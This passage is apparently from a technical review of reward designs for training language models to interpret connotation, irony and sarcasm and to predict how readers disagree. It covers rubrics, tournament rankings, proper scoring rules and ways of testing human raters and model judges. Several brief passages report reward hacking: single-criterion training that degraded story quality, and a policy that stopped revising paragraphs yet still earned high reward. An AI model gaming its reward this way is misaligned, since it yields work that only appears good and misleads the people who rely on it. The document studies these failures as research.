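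The last criterion has a different weakness. All three answers avoid the pitfall and earn the 0.9, so it doesn't help separate A from C. A blank answer would also avoid the pitfall and would score 0.23.

If the second criterion were compulsory, C would score zero. But this would commit the rubric to one reading of "slashed", which would be wrong if the sentence came from the minister's own campaign leaflet. A judge giving a single score might also catch C's error, since it considers the answer as a whole, but it would have to rely on its own sense of what "slashed" implies, which the rubric was supposed to supply.

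A model can also work out criteria from answers that already have scores. *MatrixReward* (2026) shows a model four ranked answers to a prompt and asks it for three to five criteria relevant to the differences between them, each weighted from 1 to 3. If the top-ranked answer used vivid imagery, for example, the rubric might well include vivid imagery as a criterion.

### Swapping one word

Readers can check part of an explanation without having to judge the explanation itself. Answer C implies that people will think the writer likes the cut more if the verb is "slashed" than if it is "trimmed". A simple experiment can test this:

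1. Write two versions of a passage that differ only in the verb.
2. Show each version to a different group of readers, so that nobody sees both and guesses the purpose.
3. Ask both groups how large the cut was and whether the writer approves of it.
4. Take the difference between the groups' answers as the effect of the verb, and reward explanations that predict its direction.

The result works like a gold label, provided that the policy states its prediction in a fixed form that a program can check.

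A few dozen readers would probably be enough to detect a difference in connotation between "slashed" and "trimmed", but subtler pairs need many more. If 20% of readers think the writer disapproves when the verb is "reduced", and 30% think so when it is "cut", each group needs about 290 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

"Slashed" also implies a bigger cut than "trimmed", so it would help to give the same figure in both versions, such as "slashed the budget by 10%" and "trimmed the budget by 10%". The figure has to suit both verbs, since "trimmed the budget by 60%" sounds like a joke.

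The check is partial because it shows what changed but not why. A model could pass the check by correctly predicting that "slashed" sounds hostile, even if it attributed the hostility to the sound of the letters "sl". The method also suits connotation better than irony. Replacing "Great" with "Oh no" in the remark about the meeting removes the irony, but it also removes the praise, so the readers' answers wouldn't show which part of an explanation was right.

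### Rewards for implied attitudes and emotions

A connotation reward could use parts of some projects on related problems. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines a bias it calls "connotative charge", with examples such as "the regime" instead of "the government" and "demanding" instead of "advocating". The definition includes a rule for deciding which side the wording favours. A judge applying this rule to the budget sentence would have to decide whom "slashed" helps, which answer C gets wrong. A second definition covers euphemisms and their harsh opposites.

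Another option is to reduce an interpretation to a set of labels. *MER-R1* (2026) concerns models that identify emotions from several kinds of input, and its baseline reward is an F1 score for the emotions named. *MER-R1* objects that F1 lets a model trade missed emotions against surplus ones. If the correct emotions for a passage are anger and alarm, an answer of "anger" alone scores 0.67, and so does "anger, alarm, contempt, sadness". A model could therefore earn as much reward by listing extra emotions as by leaving out those it is unsure of.

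*Understand the Implication* (2025) trains models to state what an indirect answer means. If someone replies to an invitation with "I have an exam tomorrow", the implied answer is probably no. The paper uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. An implied yes or no is much easier to check than the attitude a verb conveys.

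General reward models are a cheap alternative, but they may score negative language poorly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared their scores for one-word answers with the words' sentiment. The prompts asked for either the greatest or the worst thing ever, and this wording affected how closely the scores followed sentiment. The researchers suggest that always asking raters for the better response, rather than the worse one, may make reward models more sensitive to differences among positive words. But a good account of "slashed" needs to distinguish between negative words, such as "careless" and "cruel".

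### Comparing answers with a fixed ladder

A judge may find it easier to compare two explanations than to score either one. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses a tournament to rank the policy's answers to a prompt, then assigns evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. Five explanations of "slashed" would earn 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 even if all five misread the word, because the rewards depend only on rank.

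These rewards also can't show whether training is working. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) notes that each answer's opponents change as the policy changes, so the average reward doesn't measure absolute quality. The method can still train models well. On long-form writing, its best version scored 52.3 after one pass through the data, compared with 46.3 for a reward based on ordinary pairwise comparisons. *Reasoning Arena* (2026), from Mistral AI, applies tournaments to reasoning tasks.

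*Tournament Style RL* compares answers with a small, fixed set of reference answers, which the researchers collect and rank before training and which range from bad to good. A judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons that the new answer wins. An explanation that beats three of five references earns 0.6 at any point in training, so a rising average means the judge prefers the policy's answers to more of the references. The method outperformed existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the answers blind agreed.

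With five references, one mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.2. But a judge that always prefers vivid writing would rank answer C above every plainer explanation on the ladder.

A short ladder of references also produces many ties. Five references allow only six different rewards, so eight explanations of slightly different quality could all earn 0.6, which would give GRPO no learning signal. The signal also disappears if the policy learns to beat all five references. Adding better references would restore it but would make earlier rewards harder to compare with later ones.

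The ladder can work without a single correct interpretation, but only if somebody can rank the interpretations. That is easy for answers A and C. It is harder for "trimmed", because ranking "neutral" above "mildly approving", or the reverse, means taking a side.

### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, combined comparisons with a rubric. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. For each criterion, the judge compares every pair among the $G$ answers to a prompt, and an answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats:

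$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The added criteria progress from basics such as a coherent plot to subtler qualities such as originality. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally.

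The judge considers one criterion at a time because an overall verdict combines them all. Motwani and colleagues prove that if a judge weighs $K$ criteria equally and two answers are closely matched, one overall comparison carries about $1/K^2$ as much information about a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. For the five criteria for "slashed", judging each separately takes five times as many comparisons but gives about 25 times as much information about each. But eight stories form 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons for each prompt.

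The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to those of the untrained model:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full rubric, scored directly | 57.5% |
| Full rubric, with comparisons | 69.6% |
| Criteria added one at a time, scored directly | 55.7% |
| Criteria added one at a time, with comparisons | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparisons. Ordering the criteria from easy to hard doesn't seem to have helped, because three random orders had win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from repeatedly shifting the emphasis to a new criterion. When they trained on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked at around 100 steps and then fell, a form of reward hacking.

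Three professional annotators preferred the method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare the method's stories with those from ordinary rubric training, so the evidence that the method improves on ordinary rubric training comes from model judges.

The pattern was different on HealthBench, where adding criteria one at a time improved the score by 13.4% with direct scoring and 14.6% with comparisons, against 8.3% for ordinary rubric training. The researchers attribute this to a judge's ability to score medical criteria reliably without a comparison, since it can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects. It is similarly easy to check whether an explanation says that "slashed" suggests a larger cut. Judging how well the explanation captures the writer's attitude is more like judging a story, so comparisons would probably help more there.

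The weights would need to be chosen with some care. If the five criteria for "slashed" were introduced in the order of the table, by the end of training half the weight would be on not claiming to know the size of the cut, and one-eighth on getting the writer's attitude right.

This method needs no reference interpretation, but it assumes that a model can recognise a better answer than it usually writes. Motwani and colleagues tested this for stories by having models choose the best of several they had written, and GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to a single random attempt. I am less confident that this would work for irony, because the hard part of explaining a joke is understanding it. A model that takes "Great, another two-hour meeting" as sincere will probably also prefer explanations that treat it as sincere, however many it compares.

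### Rewarding the probability of a reference interpretation

When a reference interpretation exists, a judge can compare the policy's answer with it. *MetaphorVU* (2026) evaluates interpretations of metaphorical videos this way, and its judge's scores correlated at 0.85 with a human's. That is encouraging, though a judge can achieve a high correlation by separating good answers from terrible ones, but GRPO requires the judge to rank several similar answers to the same prompt.

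*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate judge. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the program then measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. If reasoning about the blade image makes the reference answer "The writer thinks the cut did more harm than good" more probable, it earns a higher reward. Unlike a reward that counts shared words, this one doesn't require the policy to use the same words as the reference. On paragraph revision and medical questions, a reward for word overlap made the model worse than before training, although it helped on legal contracts.

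The reasoning barely changes the probability of most words in a reference. In the sentence above, the important word is "harm". Suppose its probability is 0.6 after good reasoning and 0.1 after bad reasoning, while the other nine words stay at 0.8. The average probability is then 0.78 after good reasoning and 0.73 after bad, and small random changes in the other nine words could easily hide the difference.

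Xu and colleagues therefore give more weight to words whose probability varies between attempts. If $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the probability of word $j$ across the policy's attempts, its weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}},$$

where $\omega$ controls how strong the effect is. (The method works with tokens, and it also limits very high and very low probabilities.) With $\omega = 2$, the top of the range they used, the weight of "harm" rises from 10% to about 15%.

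Rubrics act only as a gate. The model writes yes-or-no criteria that the reference meets, and the program skips a group of answers unless each criterion is met by at least one answer and every answer in the top quarter meets at least 60% of the criteria. Without the gate, a policy learning to revise scientific paragraphs sometimes stopped revising them and still earned high rewards. Adding the rubric scores to the reward instead didn't prevent this.

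On paragraph revision, the full method's answers beat the untrained model's 63.7% of the time, compared with 55.9% for a reward based on rubrics. On medical questions the figures were 57.6% and 53.4%. The gate might not stop answer C, though, because it meets four of the five criteria for "slashed", or 80%.

This method depends on the reference more than the others do. It uses one reference per prompt, so if the reference calls "trimmed" neutral, reasoning that leads to "mildly approving" will usually get a lower reward, even if many readers agree. Xu and colleagues suggest averaging over several references as future work. They also acknowledge that flawed reasoning can make the right answer more probable. A policy might get as much reward for stating that the writer is hostile as for also explaining why.

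Microsoft researchers took part in the experiments with both this method and *Rubric Curriculum RL*, but the experiments used openly available models. Neither paper describes how Microsoft trains its own products.

### Training a model to write sarcasm

There is no single correct sarcastic reply, so comparing a reply with a reference answer is of limited use. *ViSP* (Wang, Wu and Yin, 2025) instead uses a sarcasm detector, DIP, as the grader. The policy receives an image and a target, such as a late bus, and writes a sarcastic comment. DIP scores how sarcastic the comment is when paired with the image, and PPO trains the policy to raise that score.

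DIP gave the generated comments an average sarcasm score of 0.898, compared with 0.770 for the human-written comments in the dataset. Since DIP provided the reward as well, these scores are not independent evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their model writes better sarcasm than the dataset contains. DIP also chose the best of five comments for each output, which would raise the average score even if training had achieved nothing.

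The researchers had also used DIP to filter the dataset, removing every post that it scored below 0.5. This eliminated 35% of the posts from one of their two main sources, a collection of sarcastic posts with human-written explanations of the sarcasm. Some of the removed posts may not have been very sarcastic, but DIP probably also misses some kinds of sarcasm, and its scores would not reward a policy for learning them.

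A second measure, "factual incongruity", rose slightly from 0.739 to 0.763. It is 1 minus the text-image similarity computed by another model. Sarcasm often contradicts what an image shows, but a comment unrelated to the image would also score well.

The best independent evidence is the overlap with human-written comments. On BLEU-1, which measures shared words, the policy scored 19.95 with supervised training alone and 22.92 with PPO added. Another training term, for separating the comment DIP ranked highest from the rest, raised the score to 22.53 without PPO and 22.93 with it. DIP's rankings therefore seem to have helped, but using them may not have required reinforcement learning.

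Wang and colleagues warn that the model depends on the quality of the external scorer and that a poor scorer may introduce bias. They propose training the scorer and the policy against each other. They report no human ratings, so it remains unclear whether the higher DIP scores mean that people would find the comments more sarcastic.

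## Rewarding a model for predicting how readers divide

Suppose ten people read "Great, another two-hour meeting" and six of them find it ironic. A reward for matching a gold label treats either those six or the other four as wrong. If the dataset keeps the soft label (60% "ironic" and 40% "literal"), the model can be rewarded for predicting the split.

### Scoring a stated probability

One simple reward would draw one of the ten readers at random and give the policy a point for matching that reader's answer. One might expect this to teach the policy to say "ironic" 60% of the time, but it earns more by always saying it. If it answers "ironic" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

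$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is 0.52 at $q = 0.6$ and 0.6 at $q = 1$. The policy therefore learns the majority label, just as it would from a majority vote.

To learn the split, the policy can instead state a probability $p$ that a reader will find the remark ironic. The program again draws a reader, sets $y$ to 1 for "ironic" and 0 for "literal", and subtracts $(p-y)^2$ from the reward. The expected loss is

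$$0.6(1-p)^2 + 0.4p^2 = 0.24 + (p-0.6)^2,$$

which is lowest when $p$ is 0.6. Using the absolute difference $|p-y|$ wouldn't work, as the table shows:

| Stated probability of "ironic" | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if stating the true distribution is the only way to get the best expected score, whatever that distribution is. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) gives this definition and notes that it is met by both the squared-error score (the *Brier score*) and the logarithm of the probability given to the observed answer. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly than the Brier score. If a policy gives "ironic" a probability of 100% and the sampled reader answers "literal", the loss is infinite, so in practice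 the program has to cap the penalty.

A policy that only answers "ironic" or "literal" can also learn how readers divide if the reward accounts for the policy's confidence. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts the probability that the model gave its chosen answer from the usual reward of 1 or 0. Suppose 60% of readers call a text ironic. If the policy says "ironic" 80% of the time, that answer earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average and "literal" earns 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, so training makes "literal" more likely. Once the policy says "ironic" 60% of the time, both answers earn 0 on average and training no longer favors either.

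With a proper score, the random draw doesn't change which prediction is best, because the expected loss differs from the squared distance to the soft label only by a constant, 0.24. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) makes the same point about supervised training with log loss, where sampling one annotator's label gives the same expected objective as using the full distribution but adds noise.

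### How GRPO can undo a proper score

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still push the policy towards certainty. Suppose six readers in ten say "ironic" and the rest say "literal". Four of eight answers put the share saying "ironic" at 60% and four put it at 80%, and the program scores all eight against the same randomly drawn reader. If that reader says "ironic", the 80% answers have the smaller loss, 0.04 against 0.16. If the reader says "literal", the 60% answers have the smaller loss, 0.36 against 0.64. The second gap is more than twice as large, so 60% is better on average. But the division gives the better answers an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1 in both cases. Since the 80% answers are better for six readers in ten, their average advantage is +0.2, and training makes them more likely.

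Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect with a logarithmic reward. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, GRPO pushed the stated probability to the lowest available value whenever the true probability was below 50% and to the highest whenever it was above. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points with ordinary GRPO, and by 4 without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68% respectively, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

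*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, also omits the division. It shows that besides exaggerating a prediction, the distortion can flatten it or shift probability between answers. Comparing each stated probability with the full soft label also avoids the problem, because the prediction closest to 60% then always scores best in its group.

### Training on the full distribution

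In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to reward a 7-billion-parameter model for matching the full distribution of annotators' labels. Their main dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each pair of sentences, marking whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They measured the gap between the predicted and actual distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

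| Reward used in training | Distance from annotators' distribution | Accuracy on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Full distribution | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Full distribution, weighted by disagreement | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the majority label made the model better at choosing that label but worse at predicting how people divided. Rewarding the full distribution improved both. The extra gain in the last row is harder to explain, because GRPO's scaling should cancel any nonzero weight on the reward, and the weight is zero only when the annotators are unanimous.

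This reward needs many labels per item. If the program compared each prediction with one random reader's label, the average Jensen-Shannon distance for the meeting remark would be 0.54 for a policy that predicts 60% and 0.40 for one that predicts 100%, so the reward would favor false certainty. The Brier score doesn't have this weakness.

The evidence on irony comes from supervised training. *Perspectives in Play* trained two small models on soft labels from the EPIC corpus and compared them with the same models trained on majority labels. Soft labels brought the better model, RoBERTa, closer to the annotators' distribution. A related measure of the gap fell from 0.655 to 0.134, and macro-F1 rose from 66.8 to 69.4. But RoBERTa's accuracy on the majority label fell from 79.1% to 74.4%. About three-quarters of the corpus is labelled "not ironic", so a model that always gave that answer would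 be about as accurate.

### Whether reasoning models anticipate disagreement

RLVR usually rewards one correct answer, so it might make a model worse at recognising that people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), using hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared RLVR models with models trained on human preferences, and had the latter either answer directly or reason first. The 60 setups also varied the model's size (five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters), whether the prompt included examples, and which of two methods was used to get a percentage from the model.

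They used two measures. *Distributional alignment* is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual percentages of annotators who chose a label, so lower is better. *Variance correlation* measures whether the model predicts more disagreement on the texts where people disagree more. Disagreement is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who chose the label. The researchers needed both measures because a model can predict the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority. For the meeting remark, a model that predicts 40% "ironic" instead of 60% still gets the correct disagreement of 0.24.

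In more than 90% of comparisons on either measure, asking a model to state a percentage worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them. The main results therefore use stated percentages.

On the most disputed texts, where the minority was at least a third of the annotators, the RLVR models had better distributional alignment than the preference-trained models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen texts they had better alignment in 62%, and variance correlation did not differ significantly. Making the RLVR models reason for longer rarely helped. But reasoning before answering helped the preference-trained models, so reasoning itself is probably not why the RLVR models did worse on disputed texts.

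The difference was modest, which a win rate doesn't show. Averaged over the five datasets and both kinds of prompt, the RLVR models' percentages on the disputed texts were off by 25.5 points. The preference-trained models were off by 22.5 points when they reasoned first and 25.1 when they answered directly. All three averages are worse than answering 50% every time, which can't be off by more than 17 points on these texts. The models weren't told that the texts were disputed, and they often failed to detect this.

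Ni and colleagues read 40 examples on which DeepSeek-R1, trained with RLVR, differed from its preference-trained counterpart. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1's output focused on the annotation guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the other model's output took account of people's different backgrounds.

However, the four smaller "RLVR" models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers and hadn't gone through RLVR, and none of the models had been rewarded for predicting disagreement. The study is a reason to be careful about replacing annotators with a reasoning model, but it is little evidence against RLVR with a proper scoring rule. ModernBERT, a small model trained with squared error on annotators' actual percentages, was off by only 9 to 15 points on the disputed texts in four of the five datasets.

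Reasoning has had mixed results on related tasks. In simulated surveys, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that reasoning didn't consistently bring models' answers closer to those of different groups, and sometimes moved them further away. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) predicted individual respondents' answers and found that reasoning raised the correlation with their real answers by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4, with no significant change for Ministral 3. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models reasoned for longer about items that divided people, but their answers still matched people's answers less closely than people's answers matched each other. None of these tasks involved irony, and predicting a survey respondent's answers may depend more on biographical facts than on reading a text.

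### Predicting individual readers

A policy can also learn to predict each reader separately. The reward is then an ordinary label match, because each annotator's actual label is known. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* included this as a task alongside predicting soft labels. In one of its examples, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of the reply at 1, 1, 2 and 3 out of 6, so a model has to predict which annotators would see some sarcasm in a plain "hi". For this task, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) showed a language model other labels from the same annotator. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tried sampling several predictions and choosing the best, without success so far.

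Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, gave each annotator a separate set of parameters. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had marked for moral values such as fairness and loyalty, usually with three or four annotators per tweet. A shared model, BERT, turned each tweet into numbers, and a final layer adjusted the prediction for each annotator. The simplest version added a fixed bias for each label, which could represent someone who calls nearly everything unfair. A larger version could learn that an annotator responds differently to different kinds of tweet.

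Macro-F1 on individual annotators' labels was 62.6 without the extra layer, 66.8 with the biases and 72.8 with the larger version. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because a model that makes the same prediction for every annotator must be wrong about at least one of them whenever they disagree. The larger gain suggests that the annotators also had consistent habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found such habits in how four annotators per task labelled sentence pairs and explained their choices. The habits were hard to see in single annotations but detectable once the researchers reduced the influence of the content.

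These models work worst for people with unusual opinions. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and measured how often each annotator disagreed with others. A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement raised the squared prediction error by about 0.025, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The number of labels an annotator contributed had no significant effect.

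This result matters because one of the main arguments for perspectivism is that it preserves minority readings. But an annotator who clicks at random also disagrees with everyone and is impossible to predict, so carelessness may explain part of the result. Lowmanstone and colleagues also left out the irony and sarcasm datasets from the LeWiDi competition, because their items combine two texts and the algorithms required a single text.

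### Accepting several answers

A policy that answers in free text can list several interpretations. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give a fixed number of distinct answers and a confidence for each. The reward is one point for each answer in the accepted set, minus the average squared error of the confidences. For "trimmed", the accepted set might contain both "neutral" and "mildly approving".

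On a medical dataset with several plausible diagnoses per patient, the version without confidences averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses in a set of three, compared with 0.62 from sampling a model trained to give one. But its first answer was correct only 42% of the time, down from 50%. On programming problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%. The confidences wouldn't show how readers divide, because they estimate whether each answer is acceptable. If both readings of "trimmed" are acceptable, the best confidence for each is 100%, even if nine readers in ten prefer one.

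Developers must also choose whether to reward an answer against one reader's response or everyone's. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied this choice using Reddit users' recommendations of films, books and music. The usual method drew one user and gave the model credit only for titles that user had named. On the film data, the draw accounted for 85% of the variation in the advantages, so the model's reward depended mostly on which user was drawn.

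Li and colleagues gave credit for any title that at least one user had named. Their method matched the older method's 2,000-step results in 25% to 53% as many steps. On ProtoQA, where about 100 people answer each question, it also raised the share of their answers found in the model's top ten by 3.7 percentage points.

The same approach could reward any interpretation of "slashed" that at least one of several readers wrote, though a grader would have to decide when two interpretations mean the same thing. It would be useless for a yes-or-no question about irony, because if six readers say "ironic" and four say "literal", both answers get full reward and the model learns nothing from GRPO. The approach would also reward one reader's careless interpretation as much as one that every reader shares.

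### Scarce labels, uninformed readers and single answers

The main practical objection to soft labels is that few datasets have enough readers per text to measure the split accurately. A proper scoring rule reduces this problem because it lets a model learn from a single reader's label per text. One label can't show that 60% of readers find a particular remark ironic, but the model can learn from thousands of similar remarks how often readers find that kind of remark ironic.

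Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Judging with Confidence* on models that predict which of two chatbot responses people will prefer. They trained one version by GRPO, with the Brier score as the reward, on 50,000 comparisons with one label each, and another by SFT on 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. The mean squared error against the ten-label percentages was 0.076 for GRPO and 0.097 for SFT with one base model, and 0.089 for GRPO and 0.114 for SFT with the other. For both base models, training with a logarithmic reward produced less accurate predictions than training with the Brier score.

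The researchers attribute the advantage to the larger number of different comparisons. SFT might have benefited from those too, so the experiment is better evidence for collecting more texts than for using reinforcement learning. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, who may disagree in simpler ways than people do. On comparisons labelled by three human experts, the better GRPO model with the Brier score matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but that test didn't measure how well it predicted disagreement. Measuring that still requires some texts labelled by many people each.

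*Label smoothing* is an alternative that needs no additional readers. It trains a model on a slightly softened majority label, such as 90% "ironic" and 10% "literal" for every remark that most readers found ironic. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that studies of soft labels have often not compared them systematically with label smoothing. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned which texts divide readers or has only become less confident about all of them.

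A more basic objection is that a predicted split doesn't show which reading is better informed. The four readers who took the meeting remark as sincere might know that its writer is a consultant who bills by the hour, while the six who took it as ironic are guessing. A policy that correctly predicts 60% "ironic" may still be wrong about what the writer meant. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates annotators' mistakes from differences in what they believe, but a scoring rule rewards predicting both. If everyone finds a remark ironic but one label in ten is a random click, the prediction that scores best is 95% "ironic".

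Both problems shrink if the readers and the policy are given the writer's identity and control questions screen out careless annotators. But the writer's own label is the better target when the goal is to identify what the writer meant.

Users may just want a yes-or-no answer about whether a remark is ironic. They can get one by applying a threshold to the model's stated probability, and different users can choose different thresholds. For example, an assistant designed to avoid taking jokes seriously might check with the user whenever the probability of irony is above 30%.

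A single reward can also train a model both to choose an answer and to predict how many readers share it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) asks the policy for one answer and a confidence $c$, gives a point if the answer matches the reference, and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. Six readers in ten call the meeting remark ironic. If the reference is the answer of a randomly drawn reader, "ironic" with 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and "literal" with 40% confidence earns 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. "Ironic" with 100% confidence earns only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. The policy earns the most by giving the majority's answer with a confidence equal to the share of readers who agree.

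## Testing human raters and model judges before training

Most of the rewards described so far come from human raters or from models used in their place, and both misread texts. Before training, developers can measure how often each grader errs by testing it on texts whose interpretations they already trust and counting the mistakes.

### What a test set needs

A grader can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these mistakes, so the test set needs plenty of right and wrong answers, and the error rate for each needs to be calculated separately.

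For irony, the most trustworthy readings are those on which the author and nearly all readers agree. The test also needs enough of them to estimate a judge's error rate precisely. If a judge wrongly calls 20% of sincere remarks ironic, a test with 50 sincere remarks will measure that rate to within about 11 percentage points, and one with 250 to within about 5.

The test should also include contested remarks, but with a separate score. If 60% of readers call a remark ironic, no judge can agree with more than 60% of them, so 60% agreement is the best possible score on that remark, though it would be very poor on one that everybody understands. If both kinds of remark are scored together, a low score could mean either that the judge is bad at irony or that the test has many remarks that divide readers.

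Pairs of nearly identical items can show what a judge is responding to. Its reading of "Great, another two-hour meeting." should probably change if the prompt adds that the writer is a consultant who bills by the hour, but its opinion of an explanation shouldn't change if a line is added about the explanation's popularity. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that seven model judges, including GPT-4.1, changed their scores in response to cues like the second, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found an answer helpful.

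If the judge gives probabilities, the test can also check its *calibration*. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right. Developers can correct an overconfident judge by adjusting its scores, but only if it usually gives better answers higher scores.

Finally, several people should grade the same items. A kappa of 0.5 between a judge and a person is respectable if two people also reach only 0.5 with each other, but poor if the two people reach 0.9.

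### Who recognises whose sarcasm

Human raters need testing as well, because their backgrounds affect their mistakes. Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, collected one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones from each of 60 people. Half were women from the UK and half were men from the US, all aged 25 to 34. Six groups of readers then labelled each set of tweets. One group had the same background as the tweeters, four differed in one respect, and one differed in age, gender and country.

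The published precision and recall imply these error rates:

| Readers | UK women's tweets: missed sarcasm | False positives | US men's tweets: missed sarcasm | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same background | 37% | 11% | 49% | 20% |
| Over 45 | 37% | 23% | 42% | 21% |
| Other gender | 32% | 14% | 37% | 23% |
| Other country | 37% | 15% | 46% | 25% |
| Fluent but non-native | 38% | 21% | 46% | 33% |
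| Over 45, other gender and country | 38% | 25% | 53% | 28% |

On the women's tweets, the groups missed similar amounts of sarcasm but differed widely in how often they saw sarcasm that wasn't there. They would have scored about equally on a qualifying test made up only of sarcastic tweets.

Raters' age significantly affected results on the women's tweets but not on the men's. Non-native speakers had significantly lower precision on both. Country alone had no significant effect, although the paper's abstract lists it as influential. Young American women recognised significantly more of the young American men's sarcasm than other young American men did, so hiring raters who resemble the tweets' authors isn't always best.

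That last result is fairly weak (p = 0.034), given that Oprea and Magdy made many comparisons and each set of tweets had only 30 sarcastic ones. The effects of age and native language on precision are harder to dismiss, with p-values of 0.0005 and 0.0003 on the women's tweets. The study can't show whether British women's sarcasm is easier to recognise because they are British or because they are women, since it included no tweets by British men or American women.

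In a second version, readers had to open each tweet on Twitter and could look at the author's profile and surrounding tweets. Native language no longer had a significant effect, but age still did for the women's tweets. Context didn't make the readers more accurate overall. Young British women missed 28% of other young British women's sarcasm instead of 37%, but their false positives rose from 11% to 18%, and their F1 stayed at 0.64. Perhaps people look harder for sarcasm when someone asks them to investigate.

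### Readers who agree with the message

Propaganda adds another problem, because raters have opinions about its subject. In early trials by Da San Martino and colleagues, people rarely recognised propaganda they agreed with. This is a good reason to test whether raters' opinions affect their judgements, but the trials don't establish how large the effect is.

One way to measure raters' bias is to ask for their views first, then show everyone matched passages from both sides. The passages might be "the minister slashed the budget" and "the minister rescued the budget from years of waste". If supporters of the cut mark only the first as loaded language and opponents mark only the second, a majority vote will mostly reflect which side had more raters. Recruiting equal numbers from each side would at least make the bias visible as disagreement.

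Raters' confidence is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), 506 people read news articles, some with a browser tool that used GPT-4o to highlight and explain possible propaganda. People with the tool reported feeling more aware of propaganda, but they weren't significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. The experiment didn't compare readers who agreed with an article with those who didn't.

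### Judges that see puns everywhere

Separate error rates are just as important for model judges. In *Puns Lost in Translation*, Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026) asked four models whether French translations of English puns still contained wordplay. Native French speakers trained in translation had already labelled the translations and found wordplay in 44% of them. The first column below comes from a separate set of professional translations that all contained wordplay.

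| Judge | Professional puns accepted | Other puns accepted | Translations without a pun accepted | Accuracy on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 89% | 45% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 93% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 95% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 98% | 91% | 49% |

GPT-5.1 is clearly the best judge, although it scores worst on the professional puns. A test on those puns alone would have ranked Qwen first, but Qwen accepts nearly everything, so it would approve a translation with a pun only slightly more often than one without. Gemini was right less often than a judge that always answered "no wordplay", which would have been right 56% of the time.

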